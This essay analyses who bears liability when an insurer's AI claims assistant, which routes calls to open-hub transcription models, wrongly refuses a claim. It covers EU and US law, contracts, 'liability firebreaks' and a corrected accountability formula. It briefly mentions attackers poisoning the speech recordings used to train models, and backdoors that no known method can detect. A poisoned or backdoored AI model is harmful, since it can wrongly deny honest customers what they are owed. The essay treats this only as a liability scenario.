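The reply is less convincing when the operator has been careful. Suppose the insurer had screened and tested harbour/phone-calls and compared its transcripts with those from voxline/english-large. It could still refuse an honest claim if an attacker had poisoned recordings used to train both models. The insurer would hardly deserve blame, and the attacker might never be found. This would leave a real gap in blame, but the insurer would still have to put things right by paying the customer what it owed.

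If only the operator ever answers for a harm, though, authors can exaggerate without consequence and hubs have little reason to check them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes taking account of each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the user's own responsibility. The fairest arrangement is probably for the insurer to compensate the customer in full and then recover what it can from its suppliers. Whether it can recover anything depends largely on the law and its contracts.

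### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets safety duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, but it doesn't give the customer a right to compensation. Most of the relevant duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not handling car insurance claims. The claims assistant is therefore probably not high-risk, although it would be if the insurer also used it to price health insurance.

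Article 25 of the AI Act (current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a European Commission site) divides the duties for high-risk systems along the supply chain. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the insurer had bought its assistant from a software company and then used it to price health insurance, the insurer would become the provider. The software company would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

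Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and each component supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. An amendment in July 2026 added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide. The term does not appear in the earlier wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*.

Suppliers are exempt if they publish their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The supplier of an openly licensed model that only transcribes speech is therefore probably exempt, but the supplier of a general-purpose language model that the insurer uses for translation is not. The sentence that creates the exemption does not list "AI model" as a component, but excluding general-purpose models would be unnecessary if models could not count as components. According to the AI Act Service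 Desk's *Recital 89*, the EU wants exempt developers to provide documents such as model cards but doesn't require them to.

The exemption frees the model's author, but the insurer keeps its own duties and has to meet them without the author's help. The exemption also doesn't cover every model that is free to download. Some licences forbid commercial use, so they aren't open source, and some hub models list no licence at all.

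A planner that picks models while it runs makes written agreements even harder. Schnurr points out that a provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, and that the operator of a service may not know that a high-risk system is calling it. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. Each of those suppliers would collect information from its own suppliers.

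This would make the duty practical but exempt most hub authors, because they have no contract with the operator. Companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, and large suppliers would benefit from a narrower duty. Under either reading, an operator of a high-risk system would find it much easier to comply if it used a closed catalogue rather than an open hub.

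These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They will apply to high-risk AI built into other products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation.

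### The new Product Liability Directive

Product liability law determines who must compensate people harmed by defective products. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new directive, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The claims assistant was already in use, so the 1985 rules still apply to it, although a substantially modified version might count as a new product.

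The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes anything used exclusively for work, and a purely financial loss isn't enough for a claim. Even if the new rules applied, the customer couldn't use them to recover the €3,000.

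The customer has a simpler route to compensation, because the insurance policy is a contract. If the policy covers the damage, the insurer must pay whether an employee or a hub model made the mistake. Contracts can also work against the customer. JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

The directive would matter more if somebody got hurt. Suppose a later version of the assistant examines a photograph of a damaged wheel and tells the customer that the car is safe to drive. The wheel then fails and the customer breaks an arm. If a court finds the assistant defective because of its photo model, the customer's options depend on how the author supplied that model:

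| How the author supplied the photo model | Whom the customer can claim from | Who may bear the final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, outside any commercial activity | The insurer | The insurer |
| Commercially | The insurer or the author, each for the full amount | Both, depending on what the insurer can recover from the author |
| Commercially, by a small firm that the insurer has agreed not to pursue | The insurer or the author, each for the full amount | The insurer, if the customer claims from it |

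Uploading open-source software to a public site doesn't by itself count as commercial activity. Charging for it does, and so does taking users' personal data in exchange, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid service is a harder case, which courts may have to settle.

When a model connected by an open-hub planner fails, a court could well decide that the operator integrated it, because the operator's own planner chose the model and connected it. The operator might argue that it never approved the model. The directive offers some support for this, because a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component merely by making the connection technically possible. But that rule fits products such as televisions, where the customer chooses what to install.

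Not knowing about the defect also wouldn't excuse the insurer unless it proved that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed it. This defence might cover a backdoor that no known method can find, but not a fault that an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed. Individual countries can restrict the defence. If an attacker exploited a weakness that made the assistant defective, the insurer would still be fully liable to the customer.

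Another proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people to prove that a company's fault caused harm through AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Parliament is divided over reviving it. In a debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that Europe already had enough regulation.

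Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, write that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. That may be true of laws written specifically for agents, but the companies that run agents are still subject to ordinary contract and product law.

### US law, licences and hub terms

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so the customer would mainly rely on state law. The claim against the insurer would again be for breach of contract, and many states allow extra damages if an insurer refuses a claim in bad faith. Suing the model's author would be much harder, because courts often reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses and don't always treat software as a product.

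US insurance regulators also put responsibility on the insurer first. In 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, which many states have since issued. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to vet third-party AI systems and, where appropriate, to seek a contractual right to audit the supplier.

A hub model rarely comes with such terms. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, both common on Hugging Face, provide software "as is" and disclaim the author's liability. Hugging Face's terms also disclaim warranties for its service. In the EU, these disclaimers cannot reduce what an injured person may claim under the Product Liability Directive, but they can make it hard for the insurer to recover a financial loss.

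The model card is unlikely to help either. Otsuka and colleagues describe model cards as non-binding disclosures. Talkscribe's claim to provide "the most accurate transcription you can get" may also be too vague for a court to treat as a promise. A stated error rate on a named set of recordings would be easier to enforce, if the insurer had a contract that included it.

### Accept liability or stop and ask

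The law often leaves the insurer with nobody to pursue, so some researchers want to settle responsibility before each handover. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "liability firebreaks" for long chains of AI agents. At each firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

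An AI agent has no money and no legal standing, so whoever runs it has to accept the liability. In the claims assistant, the insurer would accept it for the planner. The insurer already owes its customers whatever their policies cover, so accepting full liability would add little for them. It would matter more between companies, because a routing service that accepted full liability couldn't blame the provider it had picked, and the insurer would need to pursue only one company.

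Tomašev and colleagues would have liability follow the chain of contracts where there is no firebreak. The customer would claim from the insurer, the insurer from its supplier, and that supplier from its own supplier. The chain ends at a model downloaded from a hub, because the insurer's only contract with the model's author is a licence that disclaims liability.

Stopping to ask a person is more useful, but only if it happens rarely. The insurer handles 1,000 claims a day with four handovers each. At 30 seconds per request, asking about every handover would take about 33 hours of staff time a day. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. They also warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they have little control over. The handler who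 refused the talkscribe claim could end up in that position.

Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to reverse. The insurer could therefore extend its checks on serious decisions to any refusal that depends on a transcript. A handler who had heard the call would have the evidence needed to decide, as well as responsibility for the decision.

### Dividing accountability by formula

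Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes a formula for dividing accountability along a chain. Each handover has a delegation degree α between 0 and 1, which is the share of decision-making authority that passes to the next agent. For a chain of *k* agents after the one that started it, the accountability weights are

*w*ⱼ = α₁α₂…αⱼ(1 − αⱼ₊₁) for every agent *j* except the last

*w*ₖ = α₁α₂…αₖ for the last agent

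Sun states in a lemma that these weights add up to 1, but they add up to α₁. With two agents, the sum is α₁(1 − α₂) + α₁α₂ = α₁. In longer chains, the middle terms cancel in the same way. Sun's proof has a 1 where it should have α₁.

The missing share, 1 − α₁, belongs to whoever started the chain. Suppose the insurer delegates to the planner with a degree of 0.9, and the planner delegates to talkscribe with a degree of 0.8:

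| | Weight as printed | Weight with the originator included |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | None | 0.10 |
| Planner | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Talkscribe | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Total | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Adding the originator fixes the lemma, but Sun's upper limit on any one agent's weight then holds only for the agents that receive work. The limit is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ, where *a* is the largest delegation degree in the chain. If both degrees are 0.1, the limit is 0.19, but the originator's weight is 0.90.

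Even the corrected formula divides compensation poorly. The insurer's share falls as it delegates more, and reaches zero when α₁ is 1, so an operator could reduce its accountability by supervising less. The formula would also assign 72% of the €3,000, or €2,160, to a model whose author the insurer may be unable to identify. Joint liability avoids this problem because the customer can recover the full amount from whichever liable party can pay.

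It is also unclear what degree to give a transcription model, which produces text but doesn't decide the claim. The planner's developer and the hub get no share because they aren't links in the chain. Sun has planned experiments on the wider system but has not yet reported results. The weights might eventually help an auditor decide which component to examine first, but the insurer shouldn't use them in a contract.

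Better information from suppliers could do more to prevent disputes. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) proposes machine-readable cards that the makers of models and datasets fill in separately. Software would then combine the cards to predict whether a finished system complies with the AI Act. This suits hubs because the operator and the author never need to be in contact. However, authors can leave a compliance card blank or fill it in falsely, as they can with a model card.

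### What the operator can settle beforehand

The insurer can avoid many arguments by deciding who does what before a customer complains. One named person should own the catalogue, with the power to add, suspend and remove models and enough staff time to test them. The owner is responsible for making sure the checks take place, but not for every mistake a model makes. If the claims department can overrule a suspension, the person who does so should have to record the reason and take responsibility for the result. An owner would have had to approve talkscribe before it handled a real call, and would probably have asked for test results.

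Contracts can cover the suppliers that are willing to sign one:

| Supplier | What the insurer should seek |
|---|---|
| Planner's developer | Dated releases, notice of changes, and a list of known weaknesses |
| Host of a remote model | A fixed version, limits on storing data, prompt warning of faults, help with audits, and payment for losses it causes |
| Routing service | The names of the companies it may use, a record of which model answered, and liability for the providers it picks |
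| Author of a downloaded open model | Usually nothing, so the insurer should treat the model as its own |

A supplier normally caps what it pays, often at a multiple of its fees. If a translation service costs €5,000 a year and caps its liability at twice that, the insurer can recover at most €10,000, however many claims go wrong. The insurer should compare that figure with its likely losses before relying on the contract. The contract should also specify how long each side keeps its records, since a claim may arrive years later.

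The insurer needs its own liability insurance for the rest. Because some general liability policies now exclude AI, it should get written confirmation of whether its policy covers errors by a free model whose author can't be sued, a leak of recordings from a remote service, or a false accusation of fraud. It shouldn't expect the policy to cover the €3,000, which is an ordinary debt to the customer.

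Customers also need a way to challenge a decision, and the public evidence suggests that developers of AI agents often neglect this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about such systems. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what the system did, but only two clearly described a way to repair a wrong action, and only one a way to contest it. Some systems may have such procedures without describing them publicly, but customers who don't know about them can't use them.

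The refusal letter should therefore say that software transcribed the call, quote the words that led to the refusal, and give a reference number that links to the routing record. Only the customer knows for certain what they meant to say, and they could spot the missing "not" in seconds. Someone who did not make the original decision and has the authority to pay the claim should then listen to the recording.

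EU data-protection law may require part of this, because it gives people the right to human review of certain decisions made solely by automated means. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The rule may therefore still apply to the claims assistant even with a handler's signature.

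Complaints alone won't find every mistake. If the insurer double-checks only the 50 most serious claims a day, about 115 wrong transcripts a day remain among the rest. If one in 100 of these leads to a wrongly refused claim, that makes about 420 wrongful refusals a year. If one in five of those customers complains, about 336 people a year lose money without complaining. Whenever a complaint succeeds, the insurer should search its records for other refusals that relied on the same model and reopen them.
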